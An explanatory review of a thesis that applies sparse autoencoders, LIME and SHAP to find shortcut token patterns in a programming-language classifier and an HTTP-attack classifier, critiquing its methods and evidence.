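# Using sparse autoencoder features to find the token patterns a classifier exploits

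## Classifiers, shortcuts and sparse autoencoders

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. For example, it may identify the programming language of a source file or decide whether a request to a web server carries an attack. Developers train the classifier on labeled examples and usually measure its accuracy on other examples from the same collection. They can't tell from high accuracy alone which parts of the text the classifier uses. If the attacks in the collection happen to mention a certain file type more often than the other requests do, the classifier can score well by detecting that file type.

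Researchers call such solutions shortcuts, and the sparse autoencoder (SAE) is one of the newer tools for finding them. An SAE is a small neural network that breaks the internal states of a larger one into many components, ideally so that each responds to a limited group of words or symbols. An analyst can read these groups to guess what the classifier has learned to link with each label, but the guess must then be tested separately.

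### From text to label

Many text classifiers build on BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which is a transformer. A transformer is a neural network made of a stack of layers of the same design. BERT's input is a list of tokens, the units into which a model splits text. A token can be a word, part of a word, a symbol or a byte, and BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 of them. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, trained the same architecture for longer and on about ten times as much text. They built a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens from bytes, so the model can encode any input without an "unknown" token. They found only slight differences in performance between the two encodings on ordinary language tasks. The byte-based encoding helps with code and network traffic, which are full of brackets, percent signs and hexadecimal strings, because no input is lost before the first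 layer. Frequent symbols can have their own token, as the assignment operator `:=` does in Hugging Face's *CodeBERTa-language-id*, a small RoBERTa-type classifier that identifies the programming language of a snippet.

Each layer computes a new vector of numbers for every token, and this vector is the token's activation at that layer. The smaller BERT has 12 layers and 768 numbers per activation, so an input of 100 tokens produces 1,200 activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the work of a layer as two additions to the vector h that comes in from the layer below:

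h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between tokens. It computes a weight for each pair of tokens from their vectors, then gives each token a weighted sum of contributions from all the tokens. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. Because of attention, a token's activation can carry information about its context as well as its identity. BERT's attention runs in both directions, so the activation for "bank" can differ between a text about loans and one about rivers even when the word that distinguishes them comes later in the sentence.

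BERT predicts a text's label from the activation of a special token called CLS, for "classification", which it adds to the start of every input. At each layer, attention passes information from the other tokens into this activation. A classification layer multiplies the final CLS activation by a matrix with one row per label to get a score for each label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. RoBERTa uses its start marker in the same way, and people generally call it CLS too.

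The classification layer takes only the last-layer CLS activation as input. Any influence another token has on the label must have passed into CLS through attention by then. Changing that token's own last-layer activation therefore doesn't change the prediction, however important the token was.

In pre-training, BERT learns from unlabelled text, mainly by predicting masked tokens. In fine-tuning, developers add the classification layer and train on labelled examples. Devlin and colleagues adjust all the parameters during fine-tuning, whereas the code that Hugging Face published for fine-tuning its language classifier freezes the encoder (the stack of layers) and trains only the final part. This choice affects what an SAE can find. When fine-tuning changes the whole network, its activations may contain patterns that come from the labelled data. A frozen encoder's activations contain only what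 pre-training put there, and the link between those patterns and the labels lies entirely in the final part.

### What makes a pattern a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a small network trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but guessed at random when the arrangement changed, because it had learned to use location. It could also have classified the training pictures by shape, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Test scores can't distinguish these three rules if the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut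 as a rule that succeeds on test data of the same kind as the training data but fails on data that differ from them systematically.

They also recount a medical case in which a classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal marker on the scan, and to base its predictions on that hospital's rate of pneumonia.

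The definition of a shortcut has two conditions. The first is reliance, which means the classifier's output changes when someone changes the pattern and keeps the rest of the input fixed. The second is failure outside the training data, which means the pattern predicts the label in the training data but not where people mean to use the classifier.

In Hugging Face's own examples, the classifier gives the snippet `const foo = 'bar'` a probability of 0.998 for JavaScript. Removing only "const" lowers that probability to 0.718. Adding the letter "u" before the string, which is a Python notation, then makes Python the top prediction at 0.764. The output therefore depends on "const" and "u", at least in these snippets, but that alone does not make either one a shortcut.

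The words "def" and "php" pull the two conditions apart. "def" opens a function definition in Python, and Hugging Face's classifier gives a two-line function that begins with it a probability of 0.9999965 for Python. Marmello (2025), in *Using Explainability Methods to Uncover Shortcuts in Language Models*, a master's thesis from the Politecnico di Torino without peer review, found "def" to be the most influential word in a Python sample for the same classifier. This is reliance on a sound sign. It would be odd to call it a shortcut when the word means the same thing in practically every Python file the classifier will ever meet. (The sign is sound only against languages that lack it. Ruby functions also open with "def", so something else, such as the colon after the parentheses, has to separate the two.)

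The word "php" shows that a web request concerns a PHP file or script, which is common in harmless requests. If code-execution attacks in a dataset mention "php" more often than other requests do, the word will predict the label there, but it will predict very little on a busy PHP site. We can know this without looking at any classifier. Until a classifier relies on the word, it is only what Geirhos and colleagues call a shortcut opportunity, a weakness in the data.

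A pattern that reliably identifies a class can also become less reliable over time. Hugging Face's classifier gives the lone symbol `:=` a 0.9998 probability of being Go. According to a tutorial for OpenVINO, a toolkit for running trained models, the symbol was distinctive of Go until Python adopted it in version 3.8.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines shortcuts without requiring that the model fail. Under its definition, a correlation is spurious if it ties the label to something irrelevant to the task, and a model takes a shortcut whenever it bases its decision on such a correlation. Relevance then depends on what the user wants. For example, a water background is irrelevant to recognising waterbirds by their looks but relevant to sorting birds by habitat. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds do spend more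 time near water) from those created by data collection, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. This distinction helps when repairing a dataset, because more careful sampling would remove the signature but not the water. For deciding whether a given pattern is a shortcut, the two-condition definition has an advantage because both conditions can be measured, while people may disagree about what is relevant.

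### LIME, SHAP and TCAV

Three older tools serve as the usual comparison for SAEs.

LIME explains one prediction at a time. It removes random subsets of words from the input, records how the classifier's probabilities change, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the importance scores for the words.

SHAP uses a method from game theory. It scores a token by the average contribution the token makes to the output when added to each possible combination of the other tokens. Because n tokens have 2ⁿ combinations, the software groups neighbouring tokens and approximates the scores.

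TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) represents a concept as a direction in a model's activations. The analyst collects examples of the concept, such as comments in code, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations from those of random examples. The concept's vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The TCAV score for a label is the share of that label's inputs for which a small step along this vector would raise the model's score for that label.

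Barez and colleagues grant that LIME and SHAP take little compute and are useful for debugging. But they object that such methods show which inputs matter, not how the network processes them, and that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. TCAV does examine the network's internals, but only for concepts that somebody has thought of in advance. This limits its use for finding shortcuts, because the damaging ones tend to be those nobody anticipated.

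### How a sparse autoencoder works

Unnamed patterns inside a network are hard to find by examining single neurons, each of which supplies one of the 768 numbers in an activation. Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that one neuron fires on several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more patterns than its activations have dimensions by giving the patterns overlapping directions instead of separate neurons. Barez and colleagues treat superposition as unproven and cite a result in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough for each pattern to have its own.

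If superposition is roughly right, we should look for directions in activation space, which an SAE can learn from data. Each hidden unit of the SAE, together with its direction, is called a feature. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) point out in *Unboxing the Black Box* that this sense is unrelated to the one in traditional machine learning, where a feature is an attribute of the input data, such as the length of a packet.

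An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation x, the encoder computes how strongly each feature i fires:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(W_enc,i · x + bᵢ)

The dot product measures how well x matches the encoder weights of feature i, the bias bᵢ shifts the threshold, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the features' directions dᵢ, plus a constant vector b_dec:

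x̂ = b_dec + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions so as to reduce a loss, averaged over a large number of activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. An SAE typically has many more features than the activation has dimensions. For example, a width of 12,288 on a 768-dimensional activation gives sixteen features per dimension. Having so many features makes accurate reconstruction easy, so the penalty pushes the SAE to use only a few of them for each activation. Penalizing the number of active features directly would be more natural, but that count has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimize it.

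The directions usually have a fixed length of one. Otherwise, the SAE could halve every fᵢ and double every dᵢ, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or increasing sparsity. Some versions prevent this by multiplying each fᵢ in the penalty by the length of its direction instead.

For example, suppose activations have just two numbers and the SAE has three features with unit-length directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). A at strength 1.2 and B at strength 1.6 together rebuild the activation (1.2, 1.6) exactly, with a penalty of 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8. C alone at strength 2.0 also rebuilds it exactly, since 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), but with a penalty of 2.0. The reconstruction error is zero either way, so training favours C because its penalty is lower. If a group of tokens regularly produces activations along C's direction, training therefore favours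 keeping a feature for that group.

The same three directions illustrate superposition because they share two neurons. The first neuron's activation is 1 when A fires at full strength and 0.6 when C does. Someone looking only at that neuron would see it respond to two different things, even though A and C could each have a single clear meaning.

The penalty also shrinks feature strengths. When C alone represents the activation, lowering its strength slightly adds very little error and reduces the penalty. With λ = 0.4, the loss is lowest at a strength of 1.8, below the correct 2.0. This shrinkage is one reason for the TopK variant, which drops the penalty, keeps the k highest-scoring features for each activation and sets all the others to zero. In the example, if k is 1 and the encoder weights equal the directions, A, B and C score 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, so TopK keeps only C, at its full strength.

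Neither version uses the labels. The loss rewards a compact description of the activations, and much of what they contain may play no part in the prediction. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for structures that causally affect the model's behaviour, and they warn that many features SAEs extract may fail this test. A feature in the plain sense of a hidden unit shows that the network represents something, but showing that the network relies on it requires further evidence.

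### Reading a feature

The features of a trained SAE are numbered but not labelled. To interpret one, an analyst runs many texts through the classifier and the SAE, ranks the tokens by how strongly they activate the feature, and reads the top tokens in context. If these are "public", "private" and "protected", the feature presumably relates to access modifiers, the keywords that control which parts of a program may use a piece of code. Some researchers have a language model propose a description from the list. Both methods rely on the tokens that activate the feature most strongly, and the tokens that activate it weakly may be quite different. Some features, called dead features, never or almost never activate, so they can't be interpreted this way.

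Such lists might show relations between tokens, which can mean three things. Shared membership means that different tokens activate the same feature, as "public" and "private" do in the example. Dependence on context means that a token activates a feature only in some contexts. For example, "end" might activate a feature when it closes a Ruby function but not when it is a variable name. A joint effect on the output means that two tokens together change the prediction by more or less than the sum of their separate effects, as "def" and a closing "end" might do for Ruby.

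A ranked list of top tokens gives direct evidence only of shared membership. To show that a feature depends on context, the analyst has to compare occurrences of one token across many texts, including those where the feature doesn't activate. A list of activations can't show a joint effect, because that is an effect on the classifier's output. To measure it, the analyst has to change the tokens both separately and together.

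## A classifier of programming languages

Marmello tried LIME, SHAP, TCAV and SAEs on two classifiers. One assigns attack types to web requests. It was trained on private data and does poorly on other data. The other, Hugging Face's programming-language classifier, is publicly available and makes almost no mistakes on its test data. Marmello used it as a reference case because programmers already know how Go differs from Ruby and can judge whether a method's findings make sense. A method that misses "func" and "def" here is unlikely to find an unfamiliar pattern in web traffic.

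The language classifier has six layers and chooses between Go, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and Ruby. Its encoder is Hugging Face's *CodeBERTa*, which has 84 million parameters and learned to predict masked tokens in about two million functions from GitHub. Marmello describes this training as next-token prediction, which is a different task because the model sees only the text before the token it predicts. The tokenizer learned its vocabulary from the same code and splits code into a third to a half fewer tokens than the tokenizers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

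Marmello used the test portion of CodeSearchNet, the collection from which Hugging Face also took its training data. The test portion holds 100,529 functions, of which 28,391 are in PHP and only 2,279 in Ruby. A classifier that got every Ruby function wrong and everything else right would still have an accuracy of 97.7%. Hugging Face also computes the F1 score, which penalizes both missed functions and false alarms, and averages it over the six languages with equal weight. Both accuracy and F1 exceed 0.999.

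Because these samples resemble the training data, they can't show where relying on a pattern would make the classifier fail. Every sample is a function, so practically every Go sample must contain "func". A classifier that detected only this word could identify Go almost as well as one that used the whole syntax.

### What LIME and SHAP found

Marmello began by writing a short Python function and its Java equivalent by hand. LIME gave its highest scores to "def" for Python and to "println", "void" and "public" for Java. The only ordinary word among the high scorers was "example". SHAP's results were broadly similar, but because it also scores punctuation and whitespace, it highlighted `():` in the Python function and a line break at the end of the Java one.

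Marmello then wrote code designed to mislead the classifier. Ruby shares "def" with Python but closes its functions with "end", so he wrote a Python function with a variable named "end" and the word "return" inside a string. According to LIME, "end" was the only word that mattered for the Ruby label. SHAP scored each occurrence of "end" separately, and in its scores `():` counted against Ruby, but too weakly to offset them. So the classifier responds to some Python syntax, but a legal variable name can shift its prediction for a Python function towards Ruby. For Java, he named a variable "let" and a function "function_", both of which suggest JavaScript. In SHAP's scores for that example, the brackets `[]` were among the main evidence for Java.

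The importance of "end" is easy to overstate. Python programmers often use it as a variable name, so it presumably appears in some of the 22,176 Python functions in the test data, and the classifier labels nearly all 22,176 correctly. Marmello suspected that his examples were too short to give the classifier any context. When he repeated the analysis on functions from the dataset, keywords still contributed most, but only slightly more than other words.

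Marmello also noticed, without looking for it, that in some cases replacing a tab with four spaces at the start of a line changed the prediction substantially, although the training data contain both kinds of indentation. Indentation is a better candidate for a shortcut than any keyword, since in most of these languages the choice between tabs and spaces is a matter of house style. He gives no figures for this effect.

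To see what the classifier relies on in general, he ran LIME and SHAP on 360 samples, 60 per language, and averaged each word's scores. He expected keywords to have the highest averages if the classifier consistently relied on them, but mostly they didn't. LIME's top words were "MockTracer" for Go, "rgbs" for Java and "md" for Ruby. In JavaScript, "var" came first at 0.069 and "function" third at 0.048, with a variable called "newSlots" between them. SHAP did somewhat better, with "func" second for Go at 0.23, "end" first for Ruby at 0.14 and "def" third for Python at 0.08. The other top entries were mostly names from single programs, such as "StrokeStringAt" and "listCampaigns".

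Marmello concludes that LIME and SHAP explain single predictions well but fail to capture a model's overall behaviour. Averaging the scores probably explains part of this failure. The word "double" had LIME's second-highest average for Java, 0.23, but it occurred only once in the samples, so that average is a single measurement. Suppose "def" scores 0.5 in ten Python functions and zero in another fifty, where other signs of Python make it redundant. Its average is then 0.083, well below that of "double", although its scores add up to 5.0 against 0.23. Ranking words by their total score, or leaving out words that occur only a few times, would have been a fairer test of whether LIME and SHAP can find the keywords.

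### Training the autoencoders

Marmello got no usable result from TCAV on either classifier, so SAEs were the only remaining method that might describe the model as a whole. He ran complete functions through the classifier, so that the activations could reflect context, and recorded each token's activation at one layer. He then shuffled the activations out of their original token order and trained the SAE to reconstruct them.

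Before training, he multiplied all the activations by one constant so that their average squared length was 768. The scale affects how much the sparsity penalty counts relative to the reconstruction error. If the activations were ten times as large, the squared error would be a hundred times as large but the penalty only ten times, so the same sparsity coefficient λ would have a tenth of the relative weight. With a common scale, researchers can reuse a value of λ across models.

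Marmello took his λ of 5, his learning rate of 0.00005 and the form of his loss from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes. The penalty in this loss multiplies each feature's strength by the length of its direction. He trained each SAE for 200 epochs, or passes through the data. For the language classifier he used layers 3 to 6 and six widths, doubling from 768 to 24,576. The smallest SAEs have one feature per dimension of the activation, and the largest have 32 per dimension.

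The number of SAEs is unclear. Marmello reports 55, but with six widths per layer, the four layers of this classifier make 24 and the seven he used from the web-request classifier make another 42, for a total of 66. Five widths per layer would make 55, so he may have left out one width, but he doesn't say so.

A λ borrowed from other work doesn't guarantee the same sparsity. In Anthropic's runs on small models, a λ of 5 gave about 33 active features per token in one run and about 70 in another. Anthropic also found that the models in these runs kept between 90% and 96% of their performance when the SAE's reconstructions replaced the original activations. Marmello lists sparsity among his criteria for comparing SAEs but reports neither the number of active features per token nor a reconstruction error. For a classifier, a natural check would be to pass the reconstructed activations to the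 remaining layers and count how many predictions stay the same. Without this check, we can't tell how much the SAEs captured of what the classifier uses.

Anthropic's researchers reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread that two newer designs, one of them TopK, clearly improved the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error compared with this type of SAE. Reconstructing activations better does not necessarily make the features easier to interpret.

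### Active, dead and specialized features

An SAE feature can fire very weakly on a token, so Marmello ignored activations below a threshold. He set the threshold at the value that about a quarter of the features exceeded in average activation, which was 0.02 for the language classifier. He counted a feature as dead if its activation didn't reach the threshold on any token, and he found no dead features unless he set the threshold unrealistically high.

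These two results are compatible, even though three quarters of the features average less than 0.02. A feature that fires at 0.3 on one token in a hundred easily passes the threshold on those tokens but averages only 0.003. Anthropic uses a different test, under which a feature is dead if it hasn't fired at all for 10 million samples.

Marmello treats the absence of dead features partly as a success and partly as a sign that his SAEs might be too narrow to separate everything in the activations. But it is little evidence of quality either way, because an SAE whose features all fired on nearly every token would have no dead features and still be useless for finding groups of tokens. Marmello doesn't report the number of active features per token, which would have distinguished such an SAE from a good one.

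Marmello also expected feature splitting, in which one feature of a narrow SAE corresponds to several more specific ones in a wider SAE. He did not observe it directly, but the wider SAEs did have features more specialized for particular languages, and two features could fire on the same token in different contexts. He suggests that the model may already have computed its classification at that layer.

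The frozen encoder suggests a simpler explanation. If the released classifier was trained with the code that Hugging Face published, the language labels affected only its last two layers, which have 768 and six outputs and contain about 595,000 of the model's roughly 84 million parameters. Marmello's SAEs would then have been the same if those layers had learned to sort functions by length or by author.

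In that case, features specialized by language would come from pre-training, where recognizing the language helps the encoder predict masked tokens. In a Hugging Face demonstration, the encoder predicts "function" with a probability of 0.99998 for the masked token after "public static" in a PHP method. It gives a much lower probability to "void", which would be natural there in Java. The encoder must therefore represent something about the language before it has seen any language labels.

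### Features with high averages

Each SAE had thousands of features, so Marmello needed a way to choose which to read. For each language, he first ranked the features by their average activation on the functions that the classifier assigned to that language, leaving out features that were active for all six languages. The highest averages for the SAE on layer 4 with width 12,288 were as follows.

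| Predicted language | Functions in the test data | Highest feature average | Second-highest average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ruby | 2,279 | 1.31 | 0.23 |
| JavaScript | 6,483 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| Go | 14,291 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Python | 22,176 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Java | 26,909 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| PHP | 28,391 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

The most striking result is for Ruby, where feature 10480 averages 1.31 on functions, more than five times as much as the next-highest feature. But the feature fired on so many tokens that Marmello couldn't tell what it represented when he displayed its activations on actual code. He had the same difficulty with most of his SAEs.

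The ranking itself partly causes this outcome. A feature that fires at strength 5 on one token in fifty averages only 0.1, while a feature that fires at strength 1.3 on every token averages 1.3. The highest averages therefore tend to go to features that fire broadly, which are the hardest to summarize by a list of tokens. Feature 10480 may just indicate that the surrounding code is Ruby. In that case it would depend on context, and its top tokens would be the wrong way to interpret it. One could check by comparing the feature's activation in Ruby and in other languages on words they share, such as "return" or "def".

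In the table, only Ruby and JavaScript, the two languages with the fewest functions, have a feature that stands far above the rest, a pattern Marmello doesn't discuss. An SAE trained on twelve times as many PHP functions as Ruby functions benefits more from dividing PHP code among many specific features, and may cover Ruby with one broad feature. This is speculative, but it would mean that a feature's prominence partly reflects the mix of languages in the SAE's training data. Training an SAE on equal numbers of functions per language would test this.

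*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) looked for neurons specific to one programming language in Llama 3.1, a general language model. It found them for most languages but not for Java and C#, which align closely with other languages. Java also lacks an outstanding feature in Marmello's table, but so do Python and PHP, so the agreement on Java is weak evidence that the differences come from the languages themselves.

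### Clustering the features

Marmello next looked for groups of similar features. Each feature's direction is a list of 768 numbers, which he reduced to ten with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points close together. He then ran HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions among the points and treats the rest as noise, and required at least ten features per cluster.

Some clusters grouped features that fired on related tokens, but he found no systematic way to identify those clusters. He points out that two similar features may specialize in different tokens, so a cluster can be valid even when its token lists don't match.

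A single feature may cover a group like "public", "private" and "protected", because the sparsity penalty favors representing related tokens with one feature, as in the example with the direction C in the previous section. If it does, clustering the features can't reveal how those tokens are related.

Activations can also be clustered directly, without an SAE. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) did this for the final layers of code models, both before and after fine-tuning on tasks that included language classification. One cluster contained the access modifiers "public", "private" and "protected", another contained comparison operators, and a third joined "function" in JavaScript with "def" in Python. A language model then described the clusters. The result supports the view that code models represent such groups, and it also means that an SAE is not needed to find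 them. Unlike this clustering, an SAE can put one token in several groups at once, since several features can fire on it, and it gives each group a strength that an experimenter can change inside the model.

### The TF-IDF filters

Marmello had more success with term frequency–inverse document frequency (TF-IDF), a formula from document search. TF-IDF gives a word a high score in a document if the word is frequent there and rare in other documents, so a search engine can use it to give "autoencoder" more weight than "the". Marmello replaced the words with SAE features and made two versions of the formula.

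The class-level version treats each code sample as a document. The term frequency is how often a feature fires in the sample, and the document frequency is the number of samples in which it fires on at least one token. Features that fire in nearly every sample therefore get less weight than features that fire in few. Marmello reports that this worked for the language classifier, where he had plenty of samples, but he doesn't list the features it selected.

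The token-level version pools the tokens of all the samples. The term frequency is the strength with which a feature fires on a token, and Marmello multiplies it by a weight that depends on how many tokens the feature fires on:

IDF = log((N + 1) / (1 + n)) + 1

Here N is the total number of tokens and n is the number on which the feature is active. If there are 1,000 tokens, a feature active on 10 of them gets a weight of log(1001/11) + 1, or about 5.51 with the natural logarithm. If it fires on "protected" at strength 0.5, the score is 0.5 × 5.51 ≈ 2.76. A less selective feature, active on 900 tokens, gets a weight of log(1001/901) + 1 ≈ 1.11, so even at strength 2.0, four times as strong, it scores only about 2.21.

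The 1 added at the end keeps a feature that fires on every token from having zero weight, so its strength still counts. This limits how much the filter can suppress common features. In the example, the feature active on 900 tokens would tie at a strength of about 2.5.

Marmello averaged each token's scores across its occurrences, ranked the tokens by their highest score on any feature, and displayed the top 1%. Many were familiar keywords, such as "func", "def", "public" and "protected", although he had expected a random assortment because the code in the dataset is so varied. These keywords recurred across all the SAEs he had trained on this classifier.

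This is his best evidence for SAEs over LIME and SHAP. He averaged over repeated tokens here too, so rare names could have dominated again, as they did in the earlier rankings. But LIME and SHAP estimate a word's effect on the predicted label, whereas the token-level score uses neither the label nor the prediction. A high score means that some feature fires strongly on the token and on few others, so "func" could top the list even if the final part of the classifier did not use it.

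*Looking into Black Box Code Language Models* (2024) had earlier found something similar in single units of code-writing models, without using an SAE. One unit in layer 8 of such a model responds to the keyword "func", and the lower layers mostly pick out keywords and short sequences of tokens. Keywords are frequent and help predict the code around them, so one would expect any model of code to represent them well, whatever its developers later use it for.

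The filter can also hide shortcuts, because it favours rare features and a shortcut may well be a common token. Marmello designed it to reduce the influence of widespread or uninformative tokens, and gives whitespace as an example. Yet the strangest behaviour he found in this classifier was its sensitivity to tabs and spaces. A feature for indentation would be active on a large share of the tokens in a dataset of code, so it would get a low weight and could easily miss the top 1%.

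### The removal test

To test whether the features mattered for the classification, Marmello selected two from the width-3,072 SAE on layer 6. Feature 1992 fires on "protected", "public" and "private". Feature 2952 fires on "throw" and "raise", which programs use to signal an error. Java, JavaScript and PHP use "throw", while Python and Ruby use "raise".

For each feature, Marmello took the 50 tokens that activated it most strongly, or all of them if fewer than 50 did, and deleted them from the samples. He then classified the shortened samples and counted how many predictions moved into and out of each language. For comparison, he did the same with randomly chosen tokens. He reports that deleting the features' tokens changed the predictions more than deleting random ones did, but he shows the results only in charts and doesn't state the effect sizes in the text.

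The error-signalling feature had a large effect on Ruby, but its tokens also included "end" and "def". Deleting both words from the Ruby method

`def double(x) x * 2 end`

leaves only `double(x) x * 2`, which no longer looks much like Ruby. LIME and SHAP had already found "end" to be strong evidence for Ruby. The removal of these two words is enough to account for the effect, and the test gives no separate figure for "throw" and "raise".

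Marmello explains that common tokens such as "end" may not appear near the top of the TF-IDF display even if they activate a feature strongly. A likely cause is the averaging over repeated tokens. If the feature fires strongly on some occurrences of "end" and hardly at all on others, the average will be modest. The formula can't be the cause within a single feature, because n is the same for all of that feature's tokens, so the weight doesn't change their order. The display made the feature look like a tidy group of error keywords, but it covered a more mixed set.

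He concludes that SAEs highlight important tokens, as LIME and SHAP do, and also reveal structural relations that the model exploits. The removal test supports the claim about tokens much better than the claim about relations, because it deletes tokens without directly changing the feature. Deleting "public" from a Java method removes all of the word's effects at every layer of the classifier, including those unrelated to feature 1992. The result would look the same if the feature played no part in the prediction.

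Both features come from layer 6, the last layer. Hugging Face's source code for this type of classifier confirms that the classification head reads only the CLS activation from that layer, so switching feature 1992 off on the token "public" would not change the prediction. Marmello had already seen this in his work with TCAV, where only CLS showed any sensitivity in the last layer. A feature from layers 3 to 5 would have been a better choice for the test, since later layers can still pass its effect on to CLS.

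The words "throw" and "raise" both signal errors, but which one a function contains helps tell Java from Python. If the error-signalling feature fires equally on both words, it carries no information about which is present, and the classifier would have to get that difference from elsewhere in the activation. Deleting the tokens removes the difference too, so the predictions can change even though what the tokens have in common was of no use to the classifier.

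Random tokens are also a weak baseline. Code consists largely of brackets, commas, whitespace and names chosen by programmers, and most of these are much weaker evidence of the language than keywords are. Almost any list of keywords, even one copied from a programming manual, should therefore have a larger effect than random tokens. To show that the SAE had found an especially important group, Marmello would have had to compare that group with other keywords that occur equally often but don't activate the feature. Such matched controls are common in other tests of SAE features.

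The features still have some value as leads. An analyst who didn't know any of the six languages could have learned from them that access modifiers belong together and are worth testing. But this analyst knew the languages, and he chose the two features because their top tokens made sense to him. If he trained all six widths on all four layers, his SAEs for this classifier had 193,536 features in total. Training all the SAEs in the thesis took several days and analysing a single feature took several minutes, so he could examine only a small fraction. The removal test therefore covers two hand-picked features, one of them mixed, and doesn't estimate how many of the others affect the label.

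## A classifier of attacks in HTTP requests

Marmello mainly studied the classifier of web requests. It did well on its training data and poorly on other requests, but he gives no figures for the gap. We would expect such a gap if the classifier relied on shortcuts. Overlapping labels and classes with very few examples can also cause one, and this classifier has both problems.

### The private training data

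The classifier is a standard-size RoBERTa model with twelve layers that assigns each sample one of 21 labels. Each training sample is an IP address followed by an HTTP request, the text a browser or other program sends to ask a web server for something. The first line of a request gives a method, such as GET, and the path of a page, often with parameters. The lines below it, called headers, name the host, the browser and the formats the browser accepts.

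The 601,518 training samples are confidential, so Marmello had little information about them beyond the number per label. "Code-execution" has 166,359 samples and "Trojan" has 72. Five labels make up 94% of the data: code execution, injection (inserting commands for a database or operating system to run), information disclosure (getting the server to reveal its files or settings), directory traversal (using `../` to reach files outside the public folder) and cross-site scripting, or XSS (planting a script that runs in other visitors' browsers).

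Marmello warns that the labels overlap, since injection can include both code execution and XSS. His example request calls the program `/cgi-bin/test.cgi` and appends the command `cat /etc/shadow`, which would print the server's password file. "CGI", "Injection", "Code-execution" and "Info-Disclosure" would all be reasonable labels for it. When several labels fit, the classifier has to learn which one the labellers preferred, and a superficial sign may be the best guide available.

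The counts cover only 15 of the 21 labels. They omit "Other", which the classifier often predicts. A classifier trained without examples of a label learns not to predict it, so the private data presumably contained "Other" samples. What those samples had in common is unknown. They may have been harmless requests, since no other label could cover those.

### Substitute requests

Marmello did not have the training data, so he had three language models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4) write requests for given attack types, and he checked the labels by hand. He stopped at 258 requests because further attempts produced repeats or malformed text. He left out the label "Other" because it was too vague. He also left out the two labels for denial-of-service attacks, which overload a server, because a single request from such an attack often looks legitimate.

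Marmello took a much larger set from CSIC 2010, a public dataset for testing web firewalls. CSIC, the Spanish National Research Council, generated all the requests automatically, and they all go to one Spanish-language online shop. He used only the 25,065 anomalous requests, not the 36,000 normal ones, and put a random IP address in front of each. According to CSIC, the anomalous requests include attacks as well as requests without malicious intent that break the shop's usual format, such as one with a telephone number made of letters.

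CSIC 2010 labels requests only as normal or anomalous, so Marmello used the classifier to assign the attack types. The attack types in the last column of the table are therefore predictions and may be wrong.

| Label | Private training samples | Requests written by language models | CSIC 2010 requests, by predicted label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Code-execution | 166,359 | 30 | 1,185 |
| Injection | 143,112 | 30 | 1,551 |
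| Info-Disclosure | 113,851 | 26 | 13,618 |
| Dir-Traversal | 90,636 | 31 | 26 |
| XSS | 53,261 | 20 | 674 |
| Scanner | 14,654 | 7 | 23 |
| Webshell | 10,684 | 0 | 0 |
| Remote-file-Inclusion | 5,515 | 20 | 5 |
| Other | none listed | 0 | 7,983 |
| Adware | none listed | 30 | 0 |
| Remaining 11 labels | 3,446 | 64 | 0 |

The classifier put 96% of the written requests into only five classes, which alone limits its accuracy on them. The five most common true labels in this set cover 147 requests. Even if the classifier had labelled all of those correctly, along with the ten or so requests it put in other classes, its accuracy would be only about 61%. The test is partly unfair, though, because 47 of the requests are labelled adware, spyware or ransomware, for which the training counts list no samples, so errors on them don't show whether the classifier relies on shortcuts.

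### "filename" and "php"

The clearest sign of a shortcut came from LIME. One of the written requests was a remote file inclusion attack, in which an attacker makes the site load a file from another server. The classifier labelled it directory traversal, and LIME attributed this mainly to the word "filename". When Marmello removed the word, the prediction changed to "Other". SHAP gave a similar result, with "filename", `=` and "txt" as the most influential tokens.

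Directory traversal and remote file inclusion attacks both often use a parameter that names a file. Its value contains `../` in a typical directory traversal and the address of another server in a remote file inclusion. The classifier may have come to rely on the parameter's name because of an imbalance in the training data, which has about 16 times as many samples of directory traversal as of remote file inclusion. If "filename" were equally common in both, a classifier that used only this word could always predict directory traversal and be right for 94% of the requests of these two types.

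This case comes close to meeting both conditions for a shortcut. The prediction changed when the word was removed, and the word led to a wrong label on a request from outside the training data. However, this is only one request. Marmello says the behaviour was consistent across other samples but gives no count. Counting how often the classifier mislabels requests that contain "filename" but no directory traversal would show whether this error is common.

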